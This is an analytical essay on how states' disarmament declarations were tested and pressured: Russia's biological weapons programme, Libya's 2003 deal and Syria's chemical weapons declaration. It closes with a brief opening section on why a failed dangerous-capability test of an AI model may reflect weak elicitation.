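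However, Russia disclosed little that the defectors did not already know. Both men came from Biopreparat, which was on the edge of the programme, and Russia made its concessions there. It behaved like Pauly's careful suspect, who admits only what the police can already prove. The military institutes stayed closed, and no defector of similar rank is publicly known to have described them from the inside. Russia might have kept them closed anyway, since most states guard military laboratories more closely than civilian ones.

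A defector can also be wrong or lying. The story of Iraq's germ factories on trucks came largely from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany who had made it up. Pasechnik was more useful because the team could visit the places he described.

### The price of pressing in private

One can reasonably argue that private pressure produced admissions but undermined verification. The long talks before the first visits gave the Soviet authorities time to hide evidence. Because the dispute was mostly private, leaders could easily set it aside for problems with Russia they were more likely to solve, and Kelly says they did so in the mid-1990s. Russia also faced no stated penalty for stopping halfway, and after April 1992 it could say it had already confessed.

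But public confrontation had a worse record. The US government formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in a report to Congress in January 1984, and got no inspections for the rest of the decade. The comparison is imperfect, because the US had weaker evidence then and faced a more hostile government. But even with Pasechnik's evidence, the British and Americans had no legal way to force inspections. The treaty allows a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Iraq had to accept intrusive inspections because it had lost a war, but a nuclear superpower could not be forced in the same way.

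Private pressure therefore probably achieved more in 1990 than a public campaign would have. The joint statement of September 1992 is harder to defend. By then Yeltsin had admitted the violation, Russia wanted Western aid, and the August protest had brought its officials into talks within weeks. Britain and the United States could have refused to endorse Russia's claims until they had seen the military sites. Russia might have refused to sign, but the two governments would have lost little, since the statement led to only four more visits and one weak inquiry.

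### The American finding and Russia's denial

The State Department concluded in April 2025 that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme. Its report says that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and has since developed it further. Most of the evidence it makes public concerns secrecy and construction: the closed military sites, a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme, and expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once studied viruses as weapons. The United States and Russia held no talks on the subject in 2024, and American sanctions over chemical and biological weapons have not led Russia to open the sites.

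The department had already said in 2005 that Russia maintained an offensive programme, the Arms Control Association reported. It may have stronger evidence that it keeps secret, but the published facts would also fit a country modernising its defences and hiding an embarrassing past. A few months before the invasion of Iraq, Kelly compared Russia with Iraq and thought it only "remotely possible" that both had really ended their programmes. Iraq had in fact ended its programme. This doesn't show that Russia ended its own, far larger one, but it is a warning that secrecy about old weapons is weak evidence of new ones.

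Russia rejects the accusation. In 2021 its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, dismissed that year's American report as "information noise" that lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia also accuses the United States of violating the treaty through laboratories in Ukraine. The Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry in November 2022. In 2026 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov complained that neither the United States nor Ukraine had answered Russia's questions, and said their silence proved they could not dispute Russia's facts, as reported in Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*.

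## Libya, 2003: giving up weapons programmes in exchange for an end to sanctions

Libya had to let British and American experts in before the two governments gave it public credit for giving up its weapons programmes, whereas in 1992 they had publicly credited Russia with ending its biological weapons programme before seeing its military sites. On 19 December 2003 Libya renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Over the next nine months American and British teams removed nuclear equipment and missiles, while the United States lifted most of its sanctions in stages. The Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, stayed in power for almost eight more years, until rebels with NATO air support overthrew him.

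### Lockerbie and the secret talks

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Three years later, the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents. They demanded that Libya hand over the suspects, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose everything it knew about the bombing, pay compensation and give up terrorism. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them in 1993. The sanctions banned flights and the sale of arms and some oil equipment, and froze some Libyan funds. The United States had already banned almost all trade with Libya in 1986.

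Jentleson and Whytock trace how the dispute over the Lockerbie bombing led to a deal on weapons in *Who "Won" Libya?*. Gaddafi offered in March 1992 to let a neutral country hold the trial. Washington and London accepted a version of this only in August 1998, when African and Arab support for the sanctions was crumbling. A Scottish court would sit in the Netherlands, and the Security Council would suspend its sanctions when the suspects arrived. Gaddafi feared that the Americans would treat handing over the suspects as weakness and then seek his removal. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, passed on an assurance that the suspects "will not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions at once.

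Secret talks between Libya, the United States and Britain began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*, which relies on a different article by Indyk, says the offer covered chemical weapons. The Americans wanted to settle Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it and partly because US intelligence saw no imminent threat from Libya's weapons. They suspended the talks in 2000 because they feared news of them would leak during the presidential election.

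Libya was meanwhile expanding its nuclear programme, which it had decided to revive in 1995. In 2000 a smuggling network run by the Pakistani nuclear official A. Q. Khan delivered two advanced centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and Libya ordered 10,000 more. By early 2002 it also had a bomb design from Khan. Gaddafi may have wanted something valuable to trade, or a bomb in case the talks failed.

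The talks resumed in October 2001. In September 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, proposed to President George W. Bush that they assure Libya again that a weapons deal would bring normal relations. Bush reportedly agreed, and Blair wrote to Gaddafi to say so. In early March 2003 Libyan intelligence officials told their British counterparts that they were ready to negotiate over the weapons. In August Libya agreed to pay the Lockerbie families $2.7 billion, and on 12 September the Security Council permanently lifted its sanctions. The United States abstained and kept its own sanctions, citing Libya's weapons programmes among its reasons.

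### The BBC China

On 4 October 2003 German and Italian authorities intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Until then, Libyan officials had spoken only in general terms about admitting foreign experts. Jentleson and Whytock quote an observer as saying that, after the seizure, the Libyans "saw how much we knew about what they were doing". Pauly recommends showing a target this kind of evidence.

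American and British technical teams visited Libyan weapons sites soon afterwards and found more nuclear activity than they had expected. The two governments still kept to the deal, whereas a similar surprise in Iraq in 1995 had hardened Western suspicion. In March 2004 the IAEA's board declared that Libya had broken its inspection agreement, but welcomed its cooperation. The board recommended reporting the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council responded by commending Libya.

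One of the last obstacles was Gaddafi's demand for a further assurance that the United States would drop its goal of overthrowing him. The British brokered this final stage of the talks, and Libya made its announcement on 19 December.

### What Libya gave up and what it received

The table sets out the main exchanges, with dates from the Arms Control Association.

| Date | Libya's step | Reward |
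|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over the Lockerbie suspects | Suspension of UN sanctions |
| August–September 2003 | Accepted responsibility for the bombing and agreed to pay compensation | End of UN sanctions |
| January–February 2004 | Gave up about 25 tonnes of nuclear and missile parts and documents | End of the US travel ban, 26 February |
| March 2004 | Finished destroying more than 3,300 empty chemical bombs; gave up 13 kg of highly enriched uranium and five long-range missiles | Permission for most trade with the US, 23 April; direct diplomatic ties, 28 June |
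| By September 2004 | Completed most of the disarmament work, by the US government's account | End of most remaining US sanctions and release of frozen assets, 20 September |
| May 2006 | Gave assurances that it would not support terrorism | Full diplomatic relations and a way off the US list of terrorism sponsors |

The governments that controlled the rewards also did much of the checking, so Libya did not have to rely on Washington trusting someone else's report. American and British intelligence experts drew up the inventory of Libya's programmes, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., UK Devising Plans for Libya Inspections*. The IAEA verified the nuclear work, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the chemical stocks.

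Progress slowed once most of the sanctions were gone. Libya had declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent and was supposed to destroy it by April 2007, but that June it cancelled its contract with the United States for the work. Bollfrass's *Libya Backs Out of CW Destruction Agreement* reports disagreements over liability, costs and the ownership of equipment. Later that year, Arms Control Today's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain* described growing Libyan frustration over "unmet promises". Libya did not start destroying the mustard agent until October 2010. In November 2009, when Washington had few sanctions left to lift in return for cooperation, Libya also stopped a shipment of used reactor fuel containing the last of its highly enriched uranium. It released the shipment a month later.

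### Why Gaddafi agreed

The people involved mostly credited the policy they had worked on. Bush said during his 2004 re-election campaign that Libya had understood America would enforce his doctrine of preventive force. Vice President Dick Cheney stressed that the announcement came days after US troops captured Saddam Hussein. Indyk, who had run the earlier talks, said that disarming Libya "did not require a war with Iraq". Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said that Saddam's capture had nothing to do with Libya's decision. His view deserves more weight than the others because it contradicted his own administration's claim. It also fits the timing, since American and British teams had visited Libya's weapons sites before the capture.

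The invasion of Iraq is a more plausible cause than the capture. Libya made its approach in March 2003, when American forces were about to attack another Arab ruler over his weapons. Indyk's best evidence against this explanation is that Libya had already made an offer in 1999. But that offer may have covered only chemical weapons, and Libya went on to buy centrifuges, so the invasion may have mattered more for the nuclear programme than Indyk allows. However, centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya more than six months after the invasion, so fear had not made Gaddafi stop buying them.

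Earlier threats had led Libya only to pause its chemical weapons work. When Gaddafi feared an American attack on his chemical weapons plant at Rabta, he claimed that a fire had destroyed it. The fire was a hoax, although production did stop for a time. In 1996 the US defense secretary threatened a second plant, and Libya halted construction there but kept its chemical weapons programme.

Sanctions had hurt Libya. Its economy shrank by 30 per cent in 1993, and the head of its national oil company said in 1999 that workers were searching junkyards for spare parts. But oil revenue then roughly doubled, from under $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion a year in 2000–2003. Gaddafi gave up the weapons while the economic pressure was easing, so hardship alone does not easily explain his decision. Jentleson and Whytock argue that Libya still needed American technology and investment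 to revive its oil fields. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* also cites the attraction of foreign investment. So by 2003 the sanctions probably mattered most because the United States could offer to lift them.

Jentleson and Whytock put the most weight on how the two sides arranged the exchange. They compare three periods under the same Libyan ruler:

- In 1981–88, under President Ronald Reagan, the United States bombed Libya and tried to overthrow Gaddafi. He did not give way.
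- In 1989–98 Washington narrowed its aim to changing Libya's policies and won UN support for sanctions, but refused to negotiate with him. He moderated his behaviour somewhat and kept his weapons programmes.
- In 1999–2003 it tied known rewards to particular steps and repeatedly assured him that it did not seek his removal. He gave up the programmes.

The comparison is useful because the ruler stayed the same, but other things changed. Gaddafi faced an Islamist revolt in the 1990s and saw al-Qaeda as a shared enemy after September 2001. Jentleson and Whytock accept that fear of force helped but think it was probably not the most important cause. Some of their evidence comes from unnamed officials.

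The Bush administration nearly expanded its demands. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly argued for adding democracy and human rights to the talks. The British persuaded the White House to keep John Bolton, a senior State Department official who favoured regime change, off the negotiating team. If the Americans had added those demands, Gaddafi could have given up his weapons and still faced sanctions over how he governed, as Saddam would have if he had disarmed.

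The war in Iraq probably hastened the nuclear concession, but Gaddafi also had to believe that conceding would make him safer. The Security Council had already suspended and then lifted its sanctions as promised, which gave him some reason to believe the next offer.

### A free choice, in public

Libya's foreign ministry presented the decision as Libya's own. It renounced the programmes and invited inspectors to verify that they were gone. The prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said the decision followed "a careful study of the country's future". Blair used similar language the same day, saying that countries could abandon such programmes "voluntarily and peacefully".

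In February 2004 Gaddafi urged other states to give up their weapons and said that nuclear arms made a country less secure. In 2009 he claimed that Libya had been close to building a bomb before voluntarily dismantling its programme, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Chronology* (2011). The IAEA had found no evidence that Libya ever took steps to build one. Gaddafi had reason to exaggerate, because giving up a nearly finished bomb would have been a more impressive sacrifice.

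The Lockerbie settlement had included a similar face-saving arrangement. Libya accepted civil responsibility for the bombing, and the United States and Britain promised not to take legal action against the Libyan government on that basis.

The American and British governments probably accepted the wording for several reasons. They gave up little by doing so, because their own experts were checking the weapons. Libya's negotiators had asked for secrecy in the last stages because some officials at home might oppose a deal, and a public surrender would have helped those opponents. American officials also hoped other countries would copy Libya, and humiliating Gaddafi would have made that less likely. Bush did claim publicly in the autumn of 2004 that American threats had worked, but by then Libya had handed over most of what he wanted.

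### How often sanctions work

Libya was an unlikely success for sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged 70 of 204 attempts between 1914 and 2000 (34 per cent) at least partly successful. The rate was 51 per cent for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30 per cent for major changes of policy. It was only 19 per cent when the two sides had been hostile beforehand. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets, including an earlier phase of the American campaign against Libya, also involved force or threats of force.

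To reach these figures, they scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore count as a success even if the country only partly achieved its goal and the sanctions contributed modestly.

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the study claimed among 115 cases, and accepted only five of them.

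| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, or the threat of it, decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target never made the concession | 8 |
| The case was a trade dispute | 6 |
| The evidence could not settle the cause | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. The study credited sanctions with making Greece back down in 1925, although the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and sent warships instead. Others depend on his rule for cases that combine sanctions with military threats. If a target gives way long after the sanctions began but shortly after a threat, Pape credits the threat unless the target's leaders credibly said otherwise at the time.

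Under this rule, force would probably get the credit for Libya's decision, because Gaddafi made his approach on weapons 17 years after the American trade ban and just before the invasion of Iraq. The 1999 offer and the promise of lifting sanctions would count for little. Both findings can be true, because Pape asked whether sanctions achieve political goals on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they help. Hufbauer and colleagues use Libya to show how useful a promise to lift sanctions can be. Later research has stayed close to the higher figure. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) says scholars broadly agree that sanctions bring some meaningful change about 40 per cent of the time.

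### Threats that deter before anyone imposes sanctions

All these success rates may understate how well sanctions work, because they mostly count cases in which a government went ahead despite the threat. The political scientist Nicholas Miller makes this argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress made American threats credible by writing them into law, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting one.

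Suppose 20 governments want a nuclear bomb and know they will face sanctions if they try to build one. The threat deters 16 of them. The other four go ahead because they are willing to endure sanctions, which later stop only one of them. A researcher who studies imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25 per cent, but the policy as a whole would have stopped 17 of the 20 governments, or 85 per cent. The difference is a selection effect, because the researcher sees only the cases in which the threat had already failed.

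The same four cases would appear if the other 16 governments had never wanted a bomb, so Miller looked for a pattern that deterrence would explain. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), the dissertation on which he based the article, finds that states dependent on the United States have been less likely to seek nuclear weapons since the sanctions policies began. Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*.

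Other changes could explain part of the decline. States that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, so they have less need for nuclear weapons. Even so, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, reviewers of Miller's later book found his case for sanctions convincing.

His theory also helps explain why the threat of sanctions failed to deter Libya. After 1986 Libya had very little American trade left to lose, and it revived its nuclear programme in 1995 while already under sanctions. Later, it had the prospect of getting that trade back. In later advice to policymakers, Miller (2019) recommended prompt and meaningful relief for states that make a deal. He also suggested putting nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes instead of withholding relief until a country changes its behaviour on many issues. The United States had only partly taken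 this approach with Libya. It left democracy and human rights out of the bargain but made Gaddafi settle Lockerbie before it would deal with the weapons.

### Chemical weapons Libya had not declared

On 1 November 2011, less than two weeks after Gaddafi's death, Libya's new government told the OPCW that it had found two chemical weapons stockpiles that he had never declared. Inspectors visited in January 2012 to verify them.

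The undeclared stockpiles were probably small compared with what Libya had declared. In 2004 Gaddafi's government declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent and 3,563 empty bombs. The Arms Control Association reports that by May 2013 Libya had destroyed 22.3 tonnes of chemical agent, and that what remained included 2.45 tonnes of partly solidified mustard and 1.6 tonnes loaded in shells and bombs. These amounts total about 26.4 tonnes, 1.7 tonnes more than Libya had declared. The difference is close to the 1.6 tonnes in the loaded weapons, so the undeclared stocks were probably mostly the mustard in those weapons.

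Even a small stock of loaded weapons was a serious omission from Libya's declaration, because an army can use them at once. Inspectors had confirmed that the declared stocks were in the right places and amounts, but they had missed weapons stored elsewhere, which were discovered only after a change of government. Gaddafi may have kept these weapons deliberately as insurance. Poor record-keeping is also possible, but someone in the army must have known about loaded shells.

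The discovery does not suggest that Libya also kept its nuclear programme. The IAEA closed its investigation of Libya's past nuclear work in 2008, and in December 2011 its inspectors reported that none of the declared nuclear material was missing after the war. Khan's network had supplied much of the nuclear equipment, so investigators could check Libya's account against evidence from suppliers in other countries, but they had no comparable way to find shells that Libya had already filled.

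### What Gaddafi's overthrow did to later promises

In February 2011 an uprising against Gaddafi turned into a civil war. On 17 March the Security Council authorised a no-fly zone and military action to protect civilians. NATO enforced the zone until October, when rebels captured and killed Gaddafi. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya* challenges the usual account, arguing that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow him, not to protect civilians. That argument is consistent with NATO continuing its operation until he was dead.

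Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea felt Gaddafi's fate vindicated its decision to build nuclear weapons despite the isolation that followed. At the same time, hard-liners in Iran were citing Libya to argue against concessions in nuclear talks.

The United States and Britain turned against Gaddafi in 2011 because of how he responded to the uprising, not because of his old weapons. They had dealt with him as a legitimate ruler for years, and in 2006 Britain promised to help Libya strengthen its defences. The intervention therefore does not show that the promises of 2003 were a trick.

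This distinction may not reassure a ruler deciding whether to disarm. Libya could watch each sanction end before taking the next step, but it could never confirm that the promise not to overthrow Gaddafi would last. It had also given up its nuclear equipment permanently, while later governments in Washington and London could change their policy. Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 gave other rulers a reason to lower their estimate of the chance that a government which complies will be spared. Bell (2023) credits political consensus within the United States with making its non-proliferation commitments credible over the long term, but even a firm consensus on weapons would not have covered a civil war.

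It is also doubtful that Gaddafi's weapons programmes would have saved him. Libya did not have a nuclear bomb in 2003. US intelligence thought at the time that Libya could build one by 2007, but later concluded that it had overestimated the country's abilities. If Gaddafi had continued the programmes, he might have been attacked sooner. When the uprising began, he still had about 11 tonnes of declared mustard agent and the hidden shells, but these did not deter NATO. Neither side used chemical weapons in the war.

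A country that already has nuclear bombs would be giving up a much stronger deterrent than Gaddafi ever had. North Korea had built its bombs before he fell in 2011, so his overthrow could have strengthened its reasons for keeping them but cannot explain why it built them. The Libyan precedent also did not stop every later bargain. Iran made nuclear concessions under sanctions during Barack Obama's presidency, and Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 under threat of attack.

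## Syria since 2013: a declaration made under threat of attack

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from its weapons programme in the autumn of 2013, weeks after the United States threatened to bomb it, and let other countries take the chemicals away. As in Libya, a later government found weapons that the declaration had left out. In Syria, though, inspectors had doubted the declaration since 2014, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept carrying out chemical attacks, which he denied.

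### From Ghouta to Resolution 2118

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. US intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that Bashar al-Assad's government denied involvement and blamed rebels. President Barack Obama said the United States should respond with military strikes, and France backed him.

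It was uncertain whether Obama would carry out the threat. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval without knowing whether he would get it. On 9 September a reporter asked Secretary of State John Kerry what Assad could do to avoid an attack. Kerry replied that Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do so. Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed something similar the same day, and Syria soon agreed.

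| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2013 | The United States and Russia agree on a framework for eliminating the weapons; Syria joins the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 27 September | The OPCW sets a fast timetable; the Security Council unanimously adopts Resolution 2118, which makes it binding |
| 1 October | The first inspectors arrive |
| 14 October | The convention takes effect for Syria |
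| 23 June 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave Syria |
| 30 June 2014 | Deadline for destroying them |

The resolution threatened Syria with measures under the part of the UN Charter that allows sanctions and force. But the Council would have had to vote again to impose them, and Russia could have vetoed that. Russia's veto power made it easier for Assad to believe that complying would keep him safe, but it also made it safer for him to comply only in part.

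The United States kept its demand narrow, as Pauly recommends. In 2011 Obama had called on Assad to step down, but the framework covered only the chemical weapons. Other governments also needed Assad's army to guard the convoys until the chemicals were out of the country, so they had some interest in his staying in control.

### Removing the declared stockpile

In November 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered the most dangerous chemicals out of Syria by the end of the year, and nearly all the rest by 5 February 2014. Syria missed both deadlines, and the last shipment left more than four months late. Other states destroyed the chemicals outside Syria and finished in January 2016. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that none of the declared chemicals removed in 2014 remain, and that inspectors verified the destruction of all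 27 declared production facilities.

Outsiders could weigh and sample what was in each container, which tested the declaration's correctness but not its completeness.

### How the OPCW assessed the declaration

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to examine Syria's declaration. The team interviewed Syrian officials, read documents and took samples at sites, then compared the results with the declaration. If a sample contained traces of an agent that Syria had not declared making there, the team asked for an explanation and judged whether the answer fitted the chemistry and the records. Each gap that Syria could not explain became an "outstanding issue".

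Syria said it had never used one of its production facilities to make chemical weapons. According to a United Nations summary of a Security Council briefing, the OPCW wanted Syria to declare how much nerve agent it had made there. The OPCW also wanted a full account of work at the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a state weapons laboratory. After an OPCW team took samples at two sites, Syria responded to the findings with a diplomatic note, which the OPCW then had to translate and analyse. Such disputes could continue for years without either side conceding.

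Assad's government repeatedly amended its declaration, but gaps remained. The OPCW has raised 26 issues since 2014 and counts only seven as resolved. It says the other 19 involve "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions.

The word "potentially" matters because the OPCW had found gaps in Syria's account but not the weapons themselves. Inspectors had also listed many similar gaps in Iraq's account, and those weapons turned out not to exist. The main difference is that chemical attacks continued to kill people in Syria.

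### The later attacks and the denials

In March 2017 Syrian aircraft attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun followed in April, and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) attributes the Khan Shaykhun attack to Assad's government and notes that the United States responded to the Khan Shaykhun and Douma attacks with air strikes.

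The sarin attacks were much stronger evidence against the declaration than the chlorine attacks. Chlorine has ordinary industrial uses, so a state can own it legally and still break the convention by using it as a weapon. Sarin has no such uses, so if Syrian forces were using it in 2017, Syria had either kept some back in 2013 or made more.

In July 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons it used at Ltamenah, declare any it still had, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the convention's members suspended its voting rights. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had named those responsible for seven chemical attacks in Syria, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. They found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, and that the Islamic State group had used sulphur mustard.

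Assad's government denied ever using chemical weapons. It also repeatedly claimed that it had no active programme after 2014, as a British diplomat recalled in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*.

Russia still disputes much of the case. Its delegate told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW had dragged out the inquiry for more than ten years to put pressure on Syria, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). He argued that armed groups had held much of the country during the war, that some of them had used chemical agents, and that nobody had proved that the weapons now being found belonged to Assad's government.

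Russia is right that Islamic State used chemical weapons, and the OPCW reached the same conclusion. But the group had no air force, and many of the munitions that inspectors have found are aerial bombs. Russia also had an interest in the answer, because it had sponsored the 2013 deal and fought on Assad's side.

### What has emerged since Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The following month, the new defence minister told Reuters he believed nothing remained of the chemical programme, according to Portfolio's *Komoly előrelépés jöhet a polgárháború után?* (2025). He was wrong, though probably in good faith, because the new government had inherited weapons that Assad's government had hidden.

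In March 2025 OPCW inspectors visited five sites, including some that Assad had never declared. Reuters, relayed by TRT Global, reported that the new authorities gave them full access to places, documents and people. Besides the 26 locations Syria had declared, the OPCW now had a list of more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. The Media Line's *Inspectors Warn* traces that list to intelligence sources and nonprofit researchers, so its entries are unconfirmed leads.

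Inspectors sampled rotting, buried barrels in August 2025 and found a chemical warfare agent. They found a second agent when they returned in January 2026. The OPCW's report for May 2026 does not identify the agents or give the amount in the barrels. By then the OPCW had visited more than 20 locations and thought that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Syria put the number of suspected sites visited at 32.

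Syria cooperated, but 75 undeclared cylinders still disappeared from a site near Aleppo after it had reported them to the OPCW. The Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of fighting in the region, and Syria complained that Israeli attacks had prevented some visits.

The largest discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors working with Syrian teams found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In a statement carried by the state news agency SANA, Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 aerial bombs like those used at Ltamenah and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used at Ghouta. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) quotes Syria's envoy saying the teams also found raw ingredients for sarin, and reports that they found hexamine, a stabiliser Assad's forces had used to make it. These details come from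 a government that wants to blame Assad, but the OPCW independently confirmed that it had found undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment.

Syria corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. In July the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights. In August inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified there since 2014. By October Syria said it had handed over more than 100,000 documents (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*).

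At a conference in late November, a Syrian minister announced the destruction of a first "chemical missile", according to *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). It is unclear whether he meant a new operation or one of the munitions already destroyed in August. The OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, mentioned only the 42 bombs at the same conference a day later. She added that inspectors had identified more equipment at the beginning of November, probably for making or using chemical weapons, SANA reported.

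A lack of money may now slow the work. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the OPCW lacks a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its full dues. Dallafior told staff that operations, including trips to Syria, would pause in December.

The new government can blame its predecessor for what it reveals, as Yeltsin could in 1992. Its delegate told the Security Council that Syrians were the victims in this affair, not the perpetrators. Disclosure is riskier for former scientists and officers. Syria holds 18 suspects and says that arrests have produced new information about the programme, but others who know where something is hidden may keep quiet to avoid being arrested too.

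### How far the suspicions were right

| Suspicion while Assad ruled | Evidence since his fall | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Syria had hidden munitions | OPCW inspectors found dozens | Confirmed |
| Syria had left out production sites | The new government declared one more | Confirmed for that site |
| Syria had made or kept undeclared agents | Agents in buried barrels; an undeclared nerve-agent ingredient | Very likely, but the amount is unknown |
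| Large stocks of agent still exist | The munitions declared in June were empty | Unconfirmed |
| More than 100 other sites took part | Inspectors had visited more than 20 by May, and at least four may be declarable | Mostly unchecked |

The OPCW was therefore right to refuse to call the declaration complete, but nobody has yet shown that Syria hid anything close to the 1,300 tonnes it gave up. The four sites are also a poor guide to the rest of the list. If the same share of 100 sites were declarable, there would be about 20, but the true share is probably lower because inspectors tend to start with the places that worry them most.

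The May finds also suggest that Assad may have left weapons out of the declaration to avoid incriminating himself. He denied the Ghouta attack, and declaring rockets of the type that hit Ghouta would have given investigators evidence against his own forces. The United States could promise not to bomb him for declaring his arsenal honestly, but it could hardly promise that nobody would ever prosecute him for the attack. Fear of incriminating himself doesn't explain the sarin attacks of 2017, however, which suggest that he wanted weapons he could still use.

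### When a partial declaration pays

Suppose a target is deciding whether to leave some weapons out of its declaration. Let H be what those weapons are worth to it, d the chance that outsiders notice the omission, r the chance that they punish it once they notice, and P the cost of the punishment. Hiding the weapons pays when

H > d × r × P.

The numbers below are made up, with H at 20 and P at 100.

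| Chance of notice (d) | Chance of punishment once noticed (r) | Expected cost of hiding | Does hiding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 27 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | Yes |

Syria after 2014 resembled the bottom row. Outsiders noticed the gaps in its declaration almost immediately, and the OPCW reported on them every month, but little happened. The American air strikes of 2017 and 2018 were punishment for chemical attacks, not for the incomplete declaration. The suspension of Syria's voting rights did Assad little harm and came seven years after the OPCW started asking questions. More inspectors would have given stronger evidence of the omissions but would not have made punishment more likely.

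After Iraq, governments had a decent reason to hold back, because bombing Syria over gaps in its paperwork would have risked the same mistake.

### Whether the 2013 deal succeeded

Defence24 argues that the deal relieved the pressure on Syria without producing full transparency. If Syria had hidden just 1 per cent as much as it declared, it would have kept 13 tonnes, enough for repeated attacks. People in Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun were attacked with sarin years after Assad was supposed to have given it up.

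But the alternative in September 2013 was limited air strikes, which would probably have left Assad with most of his chemicals. Bombing storage sites could have released the agents, and nobody would have known afterwards what was left. In 2014 Islamic State captured large parts of Syria, and it might have captured some of the stockpile too if the chemicals had still been there. Removing 1,300 tonnes also left Assad's forces relying more on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin.

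The deal therefore seems better than the strikes it replaced, even though Assad cheated. Its main weakness was the order of the exchange. Unlike Gaddafi, who was rewarded in stages, Assad got what he most wanted before he had filed his full declaration, when the immediate threat of attack ended in September 2013. Once the declared chemicals were gone, the United States would have had to threaten him again to get the rest, which it could not locate.

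## Testing whether an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer that has to show its AI model cannot break into a power company's network has no place to search, whereas OPCW inspectors who doubted Syria's declaration at least knew that any hidden sarin had to be somewhere in the country. The developer can only give the model that task, or a safer stand-in, and see what happens. One success is enough to show that the model has the capability, but a model that fails might still succeed at a different version of the task, with other tools, or on another attempt.

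### Why a model may fail a test

When a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, it may lack that capability. But the tester may have worded the request badly, withheld a tool the model needed, stopped it too soon, or known too little about the subject to see that one small correction would have been enough. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the reliability of a negative result depends on how well the testers did it.

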